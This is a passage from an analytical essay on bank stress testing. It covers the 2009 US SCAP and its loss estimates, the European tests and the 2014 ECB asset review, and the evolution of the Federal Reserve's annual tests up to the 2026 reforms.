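Five banks each owe 90 to uninsured depositors. Three are strong, with assets that will pay 110, and two are weak, with assets that will pay only 80. Every bank could also invest 10 in a new project that will return 12, but it would have to borrow the 10, and depositors get paid before the new lenders.

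If nobody can tell the banks apart, a lender who finances all five projects puts in 50. Each weak bank will have 80 + 12 = 92, and after paying its depositors it can return only 2. To break even, the lender needs 46 from the three strong banks, or more than 15 from each. The strong banks will not pay 15 to finance a project that returns 12, so they drop out. Nobody wants to lend to the weak banks that remain, so none of the projects goes ahead, even though all five were worth doing.

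Now suppose the government names the weak banks. The strong ones can borrow immediately, and their three projects create a gain of 6. But depositors at the weak banks rush to withdraw, forcing those banks to sell their assets for 60 instead of 80. This destroys 20 at each weak bank, or 40 in all.

The government can prevent the run by guaranteeing the deposits. The weak banks then keep their assets until the assets pay 80, and the government adds the missing 10 at each bank, or 20 in total. This money only moves from taxpayers to depositors, but raising taxes also discourages some work and investment. Suppose this side effect costs 10 cents per dollar raised if the government's finances are sound, and 50 cents if they are already stretched.

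| Policy | Gain from projects | Loss from hurried sales | Side cost of taxes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name the weak banks, no guarantee | 6 | −40 | 0 | −34 |
| Name them and guarantee deposits, sound finances | 6 | 0 | −2 | +4 |
| Name them and guarantee deposits, stretched finances | 6 | 0 | −10 | −4 |

A government with sound finances should name the weak banks, but one with stretched finances should not, even if it has the same information about the same banks. In the full model, the government also chooses how precise its signals are, and it chooses more precise signals when its fiscal position is stronger.

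Faria-e-Castro and colleagues then add uncertainty about how many banks are weak. A government that can afford to stop a large run can risk disclosing information about banks, and it may find that few of them need help. A poorer government may prefer to withhold that information from investors and subsidize lending, which can cost more on average. The 2009 test fits the first case, since no bank applied for the capital the Treasury had set aside. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers built their model partly to explain why the US test had been more revealing than the European ones.

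The model also assumes that investors believe the government's signals, so it cannot explain why investors in 2009 trusted a test run by officials who badly wanted the banks to look healthy.

### Were the loss estimates accurate?

GAO compared the banks' results for 2009 with half of the two-year losses that supervisors had estimated for the more adverse scenario. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

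| | Actual losses, 2009 | Half of the two-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 19.2 | 51.2 |
| Second mortgages and home credit lines | 26.1 | 41.6 |
| Business loans | 21.2 | 30.1 |
| Commercial property | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| Credit cards | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Other loans | 29.5 | 38.9 |
| All loans | 141.2 | 229.4 |
| Securities | gain of 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Trading positions and trading partners | gain of 56.9 | 49.7 |
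| Total | 80.8 | 296.7 |

Loan losses were 38 percent lower than the halved estimate. The banks also made money on securities and trading, where supervisors had allowed for large losses, although the trading figure includes some ordinary income from customers. Revenue and reserves came to $188.4 billion, slightly more than the $181.5 billion in the halved estimate. The banks could therefore cover their losses for the year without drawing on capital.

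Halving the two-year estimate is a crude method, as GAO acknowledged, because losses are not spread evenly over the two years. A homeowner who loses a job in 2009 may not default until 2010, and the bank may record the loss even later. GAO's comparison covers only the first year. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve complete an analysis of the full period, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

Even with perfect data for both years, we could not tell whether the estimates were good, because only part of the assumed recession took place. Unemployment stayed close to the scenario and matched it exactly in the first quarter of 2010, at 9.7 percent. But house prices barely fell in 2009, and the economy was growing again by the third quarter of that year.

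Losses by loan type fit this mixed outcome. Losses on first mortgages, which depend heavily on house prices, were 62 percent below the estimate. Credit card losses, which depend more on unemployment, reached 10.1 percent of balances, just above the 9 to 10 percent found by halving the supervisors' guidance. The estimates seem to have been about right where the scenario came true, though this evidence covers only one year and one kind of loan. A proper check would run the 2009 models on the actual path of the economy and compare the results with the losses the banks suffered. It would also test whether the banks that supervisors had rated as weaker lost more.

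The accuracy of the estimates is also a separate question from whether the test restored confidence. Investors in May 2009 could not know what the banks would lose by the end of 2010, so they had to judge the test by its methods, the people who ran it and the money behind it. An estimate that later proved wrong could still have calmed them, and a correct estimate that showed large enough losses could have started a run if nobody had stood ready to help the banks.

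GMAC shows that confidence in a bank can return even when supervisors have underestimated some of its losses. In several loan categories, it lost more in 2009 than supervisors had estimated for 2009 and 2010 combined, and it could not raise the private capital it needed. Yet the yearly cost of insuring $100 of its debt fell from $27.98 at the start of March 2009 to $7.40 in June. By the first trading day of January 2010, days after the Treasury had put in another $3.8 billion, the cost had fallen to $4.10.

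## Europe, 2010 to 2014: similar tests, less trust

European authorities ran several tests much like SCAP, with common scenarios and templates and, from 2010, published results for each named bank. Investors trusted the early tests far less than they had trusted SCAP. The European tests are the closest comparison to SCAP, but an imperfect one, because by 2010 investors also doubted whether several European governments could repay their debts.

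The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), through which the EU's national supervisors worked together, tested 22 large banks in 2009 and ran a much bigger test in 2010. The European Banking Authority replaced CEBS in January 2011 and ran that year's test.

### Seven failures in 2010, eight in 2011

The 2010 test covered 91 banks with about 65 percent of the EU's banking assets. In its adverse scenario, the EU economy stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4 percent in 2011, instead of growing by 1.0 and 1.7 percent. Unemployment reached 11.0 percent in 2011 instead of 9.7, and government bonds lost value.

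According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the banks would lose €566 billion over two years but earn about €508 billion before those losses. Seven would end below the required tier 1 ratio of 6 percent, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The Bank for International Settlements article *EU bank stress tests* lists them as five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and Agricultural Bank of Greece. The published results gave each bank's capital, estimated losses and holdings of European government debt.

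CEBS set no separate target for common equity. SCAP would also have produced few failures if it had tested only total tier 1 capital, because only two of the nineteen US banks were short on that measure.

Both Irish banks in the test, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks, passed. In November 2010, four months after the results, the Irish government asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks. According to *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (Schuermann, 2016), a new national test in March 2011 found that the four largest Irish banks needed €24 billion. That was almost seven times the shortfall CEBS had found in the whole of Europe, although the Irish test also set higher capital targets.

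For its 2011 stress test, the European Banking Authority assumed that economic output would fall 4 percentage points below the baseline. It also switched to core tier 1 capital, a stricter measure close to common equity, and required banks to keep at least 5 percent. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gives results for 90 banks. Eight fell short of 5 percent, by a total of €2.5 billion, and another 16 ended between 5 and 6 percent.

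The shortfall was small partly because banks raised capital before the test. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have been short by a total of €26.8 billion. Banks then raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, partly to prepare for the test, and the Authority counted this capital.

Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed in July with a ratio above 10 percent, twice the requirement. In October its lenders cut their funding, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it and break it up. The test measured capital and did not cover the risk that a bank could no longer borrow, which SCAP had also left out. So Dexia's failure doesn't prove that the Authority miscalculated the bank's capital, but it badly damaged the credibility of a pass.

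### Supervisors who checked their own banks

CEBS made national supervisors responsible for testing the banks they already oversaw, whereas SCAP used joint teams. CEBS then compared the results and questioned the supervisors about them. A national supervisor had some reason to be lenient, since a large shortfall could reflect badly on its earlier work and leave its own government to cover the cost.

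The European Banking Authority checked more closely in 2011 and required three rounds of submissions from the banks. Some banks, for example, had assumed that they could charge borrowers more as interest rates rose without paying more for their own funding. Where this made a bank's net interest income rise in the adverse scenario, the Authority capped that income at its 2010 level.

But the Authority still relied on national supervisors to judge banks' loan quality and model outputs. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* (Ong and Pazarbasioglu, 2013), an IMF study comparing the US and European tests, reports that the Authority had no direct contact with the banks. Banks' estimates of default risk differed widely even for the same type of loan in the same country. The Authority could see these differences, but its data were not detailed enough to show whether they came from the borrowers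 or the models.

Schuermann compares how far the banks' projected profits would have covered their losses in each test.

| Test | Average share of losses covered by profits | Banks whose profits covered all their losses |
|---|---|---|
| SCAP, 2009 | 61% | 16% |
| EU, 2011 | 75% | 42% |
| Euro area, 2014 | 44% | 11% |

He cites work by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, who blamed the weakness of the early European tests more on optimistic profit forecasts than on mild scenarios. The growth assumptions fit this view, because the European tests assumed larger shocks than SCAP did. Ong and Pazarbasioglu measured how far each test pushed economic growth below its baseline, and found a shock of about 1 standard deviation in SCAP, 1.3 in the 2010 European test and 1.5 in 2011. This comparison covers only growth, however, and SCAP also assumed a severe fall in house prices, to which US banks were especially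 exposed.

Schuermann argues that supervisors can hardly evaluate a bank's estimates without models of their own. He is defending a method he helped to create, but Spain's experience partly supports him. Five of the 25 Spanish banks fell below the threshold in 2011, and he reports that none had to raise capital as a result. In 2012, outside consultants ran their own models on data from the banks and found that seven of 14 Spanish banking groups needed €57 billion in capital. Spain's economy had also deteriorated between the two tests, so better modeling can't explain the whole difference.

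### The government bonds that banks meant to keep

Banks hold some government bonds to trade and others to keep, usually until the government repays them. In its 2010 stress test, CEBS cut the value of bonds held for trading by 23.1 percent for Greece, 14.1 percent for Portugal and 4.7 percent for Germany. It did not apply these cuts to the bonds banks meant to keep, and it assumed that no government would default.

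Blundell-Wignall and Slovik pointed out in *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* that most of the bonds were in the second group. Suppose a bank owned €10 billion of Greek bonds and held €1 billion of them for trading. The 2010 test would have cut the value of only the bonds held for trading, for a loss of €0.23 billion. The same percentage cut on all €10 billion would have produced a loss of €2.31 billion.

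The case for this treatment is that a bank can wait for repayment, much as the US agencies argued for loans. But investors doubted that Greece would pay. *The EU stress test and sovereign debt exposures*, an OECD working paper, adds that investors had to think about defaults after the two-year test period, and about how much they would recover if a bank failed while holding the bonds.

In 2011 the Authority made banks set aside provisions for these bonds based on the governments' credit ratings. For the lowest rating short of default, it assumed a 36.15 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if default occurred, which gives an expected loss of about 14.5 percent. Ong and Pazarbasioglu are therefore not quite right that the 2011 test left these bonds out, but the provisions were modest. They totaled €11.5 billion for all governments, while the tested banks had exposures of €194 billion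 to the Greek, Irish and Portuguese governments alone.

The Authority defended its approach as consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. Assuming a default would have been awkward for a European agency when Europe's governments had promised to prevent one. US supervisors in 2009 could assume a collapse in house prices without contradicting any such promise. Greece restructured its debt in 2012, and private bondholders lost more than half of the face value of their bonds.

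### No shared rescue fund

Europe had no equivalent of the US Treasury's promise of capital, and each national government was responsible for rescuing its own banks. Before the 2010 results, some governments had set money aside and others said it was available. Ong and Pazarbasioglu report that the governments could not agree on a joint fund for any of the tests from 2009 to 2011.

Governments' promises to support their banks were least convincing where the banks were weakest. Greek banks held 67 percent of the Greek government debt in the 2011 sample, so a default would have ruined the banks when their government could not afford to save them. Rescuing the banks could also push the government closer to default, as happened in Ireland. Research on disclosure and public finances suggests that a government in this position has good reason to prefer a test that reveals little.

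### Whether more data built trust

The 2011 test published far more about each bank than SCAP had. SCAP gave estimated losses by broad category, while the European results also listed each bank's holdings of government debt in enough detail for investors to test their own assumptions. An investor who expected Greece to default could work out which banks would lose money.

Ong and Pazarbasioglu tracked markets for about six months after each test. The table shows the change in financial share prices, how much those prices moved from day to day before and after the test, and the change in the yearly cost of insuring $100 or €100 of government debt against default.

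| Test | Financial shares | Daily volatility, before and after | Cost of insuring government debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP, 2009 | +19.1% | 6.4%, 2.5% | −0.07 |
| EU, 2010 | +2.3% | 2.2%, 1.4% | +0.52 |
| EU, 2011 | −21.7% | 1.2%, 2.9% | +0.67 |
| Ireland, 2011 | +78.9% | 4.1%, 3.7% | −1.93 |
| Spain, September 2012 | −5.6% | 2.8%, 1.7% | −0.90 |

Disclosure was not enough to restore confidence in 2011. It may have made some investors more worried, because they could use the data to calculate losses that the official results left out, and no common fund was available to cover those losses. But the government debt crisis worsened in the same months, and shares might have fallen at least as far without the data.

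The later successes are also hard to credit to the tests. For Ireland, the researchers use a start date of September 2011, when an IMF review reported good progress, rather than March, when the test results came out. Spain's results followed the European Central Bank's August 2012 announcement of a program to buy government bonds, which calmed markets across the region.

The order of events in Spain suggests that rescue money mattered. In June 2012 consultants published an estimate of the banking system's capital needs, but investors remained unconvinced. Ong and Pazarbasioglu report that sentiment improved in July, when Spain signed an agreement for European rescue money, two months before the detailed results for each bank came out.

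### The 2014 review of the loans themselves

A stress test starts from a bank's own records. If a bank lets a struggling developer postpone payments and still records the loan as healthy, its reserve is too small and its reported capital too high before the test begins. The forecast will also be too optimistic, because it treats the developer as an ordinary borrower. Using the same scenario and template for every bank does not correct these errors. Countries also had different rules for deciding when a loan had gone bad.

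Before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it reviewed their assets. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) covers 130 banks in 19 countries. National authorities assembled teams that included outside auditors and property valuers, but excluded each bank's own auditor and day-to-day supervisor. More than 6,000 people worked on the review at its peak. The teams examined about 119,000 borrowers and the value of 170,000 items of collateral, such as buildings pledged against loans. ECB staff compared the results across countries and asked national teams to investigate anything unusual.

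The reviewers added €55 billion to the banks' bad loans by applying one definition everywhere, and another €81 billion by checking individual files and extending the findings to similar loans outside the sample. Danièle Nouy, the ECB's head of supervision, said bad loans rose by 18 percent altogether (ECB, *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference*, 2014). The review lowered the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion, including €12 billion at Italian banks.

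Banks then ran the stress test with their own models, and national authorities and the ECB challenged the results. Based on the banks' original records, the combined shortfall would have been €11.2 billion. Checking those records more than doubled the shortfall under the same scenario. Correcting the starting values raised it to €21.9 billion, and using the new information in the forecasts raised it to €24.6 billion, spread over 25 banks.

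The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi, for example, began with a common equity ratio of 10.2 percent, above the 8 percent the ECB required at the start. The asset review reduced the ratio to 7.0 percent, and the adverse scenario took it to −0.1 percent. The bank needed €4.25 billion in capital and had already raised about half.

Twelve of the 25 banks had raised enough capital by the time the results came out. The ECB also pointed to more than €200 billion of measures by euro-area banks since July 2013, including €60 billion of new shares. Some of this was preparation for the review, but banks were also adapting to stricter capital rules.

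Results were still hard to compare in some respects, because national rules differed on what counted as capital while new EU rules were being phased in. The ECB called for more consistency. At the press conference, a journalist asked why the adverse scenario had no deflation. Vítor Constâncio, the ECB's vice-president, replied that the ECB did not expect deflation, although the scenario did include inflation as low as 0.3 percent. This was a weak defense, because an adverse scenario is supposed to include unexpected outcomes.

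The 2014 results included up to 12,000 figures for each bank. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *FVA, correlation, wrong-way risk* that the results drew little reaction and that most of the figures went almost unnoticed. This could mean that investors trusted the review or had already worked out which banks were weak.

### What confounds the comparison with SCAP

Ong and Pazarbasioglu attribute SCAP's success largely to a clear objective, a plan for banks that fell short, and the money to carry out that plan. Schuermann also stresses the money, along with severe loss estimates and enough detail for outsiders to check the work. Both accounts are based on a few tests that differed in many ways.

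The biggest of those differences is governments' own solvency. At the end of 2008, insuring $100 of US government debt against default cost $0.67 a year. Insuring €100 of Irish government debt cost €6.09 a year at the end of 2010, and €100 of Spanish debt cost €3.80 at the end of 2011, shortly before each country's national test. The US Treasury could credibly promise to fill almost any capital gap SCAP revealed. If investors had doubted that promise, SCAP's joint teams and common forms might not have reassured them.

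Timing also matters, because US bank shares were already recovering when SCAP's results came out, while Europe's 2011 test came just before its debt crisis deepened. The US agencies also answered to one national government, whereas CEBS had to coordinate supervisors from 20 countries.

Comparing the Irish and Spanish tests with the earlier EU-wide tests removes some of these differences, because the countries and many of the banks were the same. But both countries brought in outside experts, checked loan records and obtained foreign rescue money at around the same time, so their experience can't show how much each change contributed.

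## United States, 2010 to 2026: the emergency test becomes routine

The three agencies built SCAP for one emergency, but the Federal Reserve has tested the largest US banks regularly since. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed in July 2010, requires the Federal Reserve to check whether large banks have enough capital to absorb losses in a bad economy. The Federal Reserve kept SCAP's common scenario and its practice of publishing results under each bank's name. It replaced the hurriedly prepared forms of 2009 with a permanent data collection, and it now makes most of the loss estimates with its own models.

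Banks also know months ahead that a test is coming and roughly what it will involve. Most arguments about the routine tests concern what banks do with that knowledge.

### The annual test and the capital review

In 2011 the Federal Reserve began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, a yearly examination of how much capital each large bank planned to keep and how much it planned to pay shareholders. As Barr describes it, the Federal Reserve could object to a plan if the bank ended the stress test with too little capital, or if its methods for measuring risk and planning capital were weak. It could then restrict the bank's dividends and share buybacks.

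SCAP's more adverse scenario was a worse version of what forecasters expected. The annual scenarios are designed to be harsher, relative to current conditions, when the economy is doing well. For example, unemployment has to peak at 10 percent or more, which means a rise of at least 6 points if the current rate is 4 percent, but at least 3 points if it is 7 percent. Borrowers look safest at the end of a long boom, when lenders may have become careless.

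The tests originally covered banks with at least $50 billion of assets. The threshold is now $100 billion, and banks with less than $250 billion take part only every other year. Olesiuk (2025), in *The Fed’s Bank Stress Tests Protect Americans’ Jobs and Homes*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Better Markets, calls both changes mistakes. She cites the bank failures of spring 2023, which showed that a bank of this size can collapse within days and endanger the wider system.

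Large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5 percent of risk-weighted assets during the crisis to 12 percent or more. Barr credits the stress tests with part of this increase. New international rules raised capital requirements in the same years, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

### The permanent data collection

Large banks now file a standing set of reports known as FR Y-14.

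| Form | How often | What banks report | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14M | Monthly | Mortgages, home equity loans, credit cards | Each loan or card account |
| FR Y-14Q | Quarterly | Business and commercial property loans, securities, trading positions, revenue | Each business or property loan of $1 million or more, and each security |
| FR Y-14A | Yearly | The bank's own projections of losses, income and capital | Totals by category for each scenario |

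The mortgage records contain much of what supervisors had to request specially during SCAP, such as the borrower's credit score, the home's value and location, and whether payments are up to date. Because the records arrive every month, supervisors can also follow a loan from when the bank made it until the borrower defaults, which a single snapshot does not allow. They use these histories to estimate how unemployment or house prices affect defaults.

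The business loan records identify the borrower and give the bank's internal rating. If two banks lend to the same company, supervisors can see how each rates it, which makes the banks' ratings easier to compare than they were in 2009.

The Federal Reserve keeps each bank's reports confidential. Its supervisors and economists use them, and it can share them with the other federal bank regulators. The public sees only summaries, such as the totals for credit cards and mortgages that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes. A bank cannot see its competitors' complete loan records.

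### One model for every bank

In SCAP, a bank's own estimate was one of the sources for its final loss figure. In the annual tests, the Federal Reserve calculates that figure by running the bank's data through its own models. Banks still project their losses with their own models, but mainly so that supervisors can judge how well they manage risk.

This removes much of the haggling of March and April 2009. A persuasive manager can no longer talk a loss estimate down, and two banks with identical loan records get identical estimates. But the estimates also leave out anything a bank knows about its customers that the forms do not capture.

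Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of credit card loans, and their borrowers look alike in the data. When unemployment rises by 5 points, Bank A loses an extra $2.5 billion. Bank B loses an extra $7.5 billion because it is slower to cut off customers in trouble. A model fitted to both banks predicts $5 billion for each. The total is right, but Bank A has to hold capital against losses it would not suffer, and Bank B holds too little.

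In *Policy uncertainty, financial stability, and stress testing*, Kupiec (2019) used one statistical method to build a model of a representative bank and separate models of individual banks, each calibrated to different data. He compared their forecasts with what happened to the banks in the first three years of the financial crisis. The representative-bank forecasts differed greatly from both the bank-specific forecasts and the actual outcomes.

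Kupiec's method resembles CLASS, a Federal Reserve model that works from each bank's totals. The official tests use individual loan records for many portfolios, which should capture more of the differences between banks. His comparison may therefore overstate the official tests' errors, but it shows that a common model can make banks' results comparable without making them accurate for any particular bank.

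### The test becomes a capital requirement

Banks complained that the capital review was unpredictable and separate from the ordinary capital rules. In 2020 the Federal Reserve responded with the stress capital buffer, which turned each bank's test result directly into a requirement:

required common equity ratio = 4.5 percent + stress capital buffer

The buffer is the largest fall in the bank's common equity ratio during the test, plus one year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. It cannot be less than 2.5 percent. The very largest banks must also meet a surcharge.

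A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the test, its capital ratio falls 2.9 percentage points, from 12.0 to 9.1 percent, and it plans to pay $2 billion in dividends, or 0.4 percent of those assets. Its buffer is therefore 3.3 percent, and its total requirement is 7.8 percent, or $39 billion. If the drop is 3.9 points the following year, the requirement rises to $44 billion, even if the bank's lending has not changed and the increase comes entirely from a harsher scenario or a revised model. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

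The 2020 change also ended the Federal Reserve's power to block a bank's payouts for weak planning, a judgment banks had criticized as subjective. Supervisors now assess planning in ordinary examinations. Olesiuk objects that the Federal Reserve also loosened its assumptions. It previously assumed that banks would keep growing and paying dividends through all nine quarters of the scenario, but now assumes only four quarters of dividends and no growth.

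Barr thinks the change may have made the test less valuable, because the Federal Reserve can now consider fewer facts about a bank when judging how much capital it needs. Because billions of dollars of capital now depend on a single figure, banks also have more reason to look for ways to lower that figure and to challenge in court how the Federal Reserve calculates it.

### Hedges that worked only in the test

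In the late 2010s some banks bought what Barr calls macro hedges, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. According to Barr, they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Suppose a bank pays $5 million for a three-month option that will pay $2 billion if share prices fall by half. The stress test scenario includes such a fall, so the bank can count a gain of nearly $2 billion. In a real recession, prices might drop by only 15 percent in the first three months, and the option would expire worthless. By then investors would be frightened, and a new option might cost $200 million, so the bank would probably give up the hedge before it paid out.

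Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges, though Barr does not name the banks or say how much capital was involved. He tells the story as a warning against publishing more about the tests. But the banks built the hedges without seeing the Federal Reserve's full models. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession with a collapse in share prices. Keeping the models secret therefore offers limited protection if the scenario is much the same every year.

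### Falling interest rates in 2023

Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so the Federal Reserve's standard scenario has rates falling. The Fed used such a scenario to test banks' capital in 2023, although it was raising rates quickly to fight inflation.

The direction of interest rates matters because banks own bonds. A bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses value when new bonds pay 4 percent, and gains value when new ones pay almost nothing. A scenario with falling rates makes a bank with many long-term bonds look stronger. Silicon Valley Bank had bought many of these bonds, and it failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut their value and depositors rushed to withdraw.

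Silicon Valley Bank was not in the stress test, and even a scenario with higher interest rates might not have exposed its weakness. In *Stress Testing*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Feldberg (2024) cites an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade group. Covas found that higher rates would also have raised the bank's interest income, offsetting part of the loss on its bonds. Feldberg notes that Covas may have been "talking his book", or arguing in his industry's interest, but thinks he has a point.

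Feldberg would have preferred an international standard that US regulators never adopted. Under this standard, supervisors identify any bank whose economic value would fall by more than 15 percent of its tier 1 capital if interest rates moved sharply. In its public filing for 2021, Silicon Valley Bank estimated that a 2-point rise in rates would cut the economic value of its equity by 35 percent. The two percentages have different bases, but the bank's estimate was still a clear warning.

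The Federal Reserve has since run exploratory scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one that combines recession with inflation. Extra scenarios help only if they differ in kind. Until 2020 the annual tests had two recession scenarios, one milder than the other. The Risk.net commentary *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites a 2017 working paper from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which found that banks' loan loss rates in one scenario were an almost perfect linear function of their rates in the other, so most of the second set of results could be predicted from the first.

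### Banks that copy the examiner

A bank that wants to predict its capital requirement has good reason to build a copy of the Federal Reserve's model. In 2013 Bernanke warned of a "model monoculture" in which banks would imitate the Federal Reserve instead of studying their own risks. In 2011 William Dudley, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had compared supervisors to a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never finds out whether the child could do it alone.

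Copying would also deprive supervisors of the comparisons they relied on in 2009, because a bank that used their model would have no difference in results to explain. If the model underestimated losses on some kind of loan, every bank's own test would underestimate them too.

Fewer banks now have to produce estimates of their own. The Dodd-Frank rules at first required every bank with more than $10 billion of assets to run its own test. According to the Risk.net commentary, only the eight largest and most connected banks must still do so every year. Some others do it every second year, and banks with less than $250 billion of assets are mostly exempt. The commentary says that openness may not make banks complacent, but that outsiders would have little way of knowing if it did.

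### The published test that missed the mortgage crisis

The United States had tried a fully public stress test before SCAP. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market by buying and guaranteeing home loans. From 2002 to 2008 a small federal agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran a stress test on both, as Congress required. The results showed they had plenty of capital, but in September 2008 the government had to take control of them to keep them from collapsing.

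The law had fixed the main scenario. Feldberg draws on a 2015 paper in which Federal Reserve economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the agency never updated its model's estimates or added new variables. Lenders were relaxing their standards for borrowers during those years, and this was well documented, but the model was still fitted to older, safer mortgages and kept predicting low losses.

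The three economists suggest that openness was part of the reason. The agency had to disclose the whole model and published every scenario, equation and estimate in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any substantial change would have required a long administrative process.

They offer this only as a potential reason, and the fixed scenario would have been a problem even if the model had been secret. The case against publishing the model is also weaker than the case against requiring a formal procedure for every change, since an agency could in principle publish a model and still be free to revise it quickly. On the other hand, the equations were public for six years, and the agency still did not correct them.

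### The lawsuit and the case for openness

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios and reduce the swings in capital requirements. Bank trade groups sued the next day. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The groups argued that the models and scenarios should go through the same process because they determine a legal requirement.

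Banks had made a similar complaint about SCAP. Since 2020, a bank's capital requirement can rise by billions of dollars for reasons the bank cannot fully check. Olesiuk reports that banks claim this uncertainty makes capital hard to plan and raises customers' borrowing costs, but says they gave no evidence for this.

Public comment could also improve the tests. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* argues that academics and risk managers may identify weaknesses that supervisors have missed. It also warns that banks can prepare more easily for predictable scenarios.

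In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in May the two sides agreed to pause the lawsuit. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comment on its models, its method for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 test. Several trade groups wanted firmer commitments. In a joint letter, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the Federal Reserve to write the reforms into regulation, including a requirement to give each bank details of its own results every year.

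### Barr's objections

Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He argues that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. If many did so, the banking system would be exposed to the same mistake. Banks might also spend less on managing their own risks and keep less capital above the minimum, because they could predict the minimum more precisely.

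He also expects the comments to favor a weaker test. As in the disputes over preliminary results in 2009, banks have reason to report only the errors that hurt them, so a regulator that responds to comments will tend to weaken the test a little each year. Academics and advocacy groups can argue for a stricter test, but they have no access to the loan data. Publishing a model helps the tested banks most, because each can run it on its own portfolio.

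Barr (2025) warned in his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that the test could become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". His main precedent was the history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He added that the Federal Reserve already published much about its methods and phased in important model changes over two years.

SCAP's openness caused less of this trouble because the test covered loans that banks already held when they saw the questions. In a yearly test, banks can use what they learn from one round to choose assets for the next.

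Feldberg distinguishes between disclosing results and disclosing models. Investors need the results to compare banks, while disclosing the models mostly helps banks predict their requirements. He sees dangers in disclosing too much of either, but the dispute since 2024 has been mainly about the models and scenarios. Barr also wants the Federal Reserve to keep publishing each bank's results.

### How the Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test

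The Federal Reserve published proposed scenarios for the 2026 test in October 2025, and the test started from the banks' capital at the end of December. Banks therefore had about two months to adjust their assets to the scenario if they wanted to.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized the scenarios and voted to keep existing stress capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. This removed most of the incentive for banks to game the 2026 test. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, acknowledged that early publication could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought the freeze reduced that risk.

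Barr dissented from both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) said the freeze would leave buffers at "outdated levels" and that several changes to the models had made the test less severe. The Federal Reserve (2026) described the models as largely unchanged, apart from limited adjustments that it had also applied in 2025.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
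| Highest unemployment rate | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

In the 2026 scenario, 32 banks lost nearly $708 billion. Their combined common equity ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, and every bank stayed above the 4.5 percent minimum. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this decline was the smallest since the 2020 reform.

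Projected loan losses were higher than in 2025, partly because banks' loans had grown by about 10 percent over the year. Higher interest income more than offset the increase. The Federal Reserve's models carry a bank's recent income forward into the recession, so a good year for profits makes the bank look more resilient. Interest rates also stayed higher in the 2026 scenario, which added to projected income. Supervisors were warier of high revenue forecasts in 2009.

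The combined fall was smaller than in 2025, so new buffers would probably have been lower at many banks. The freeze may therefore have kept requirements higher in 2026 than the usual procedure would have. Barr's objection still holds for any bank that had become riskier than average since the previous test.

### The rules of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The most detailed account is Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count.

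From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results if it took part in both years. Averaging starts then so that both results come from models on which the public has commented. Suppose a bank's results imply buffers of 3, 4 and 3 percent in three successive years. With averaging, its buffer is 3.5 percent in both the second and third years. This makes planning easier for the bank, but if the 4 percent reflects a real increase in risk, the buffer initially rises by only half as much as it would without averaging.

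The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. Barr cast the dissenting vote and said the reforms would significantly weaken the tests and the banks' ability to withstand losses. He had also opposed a wider set of capital proposals in March, when he said in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) that those proposals and the stress test changes together would reduce banks' common equity.

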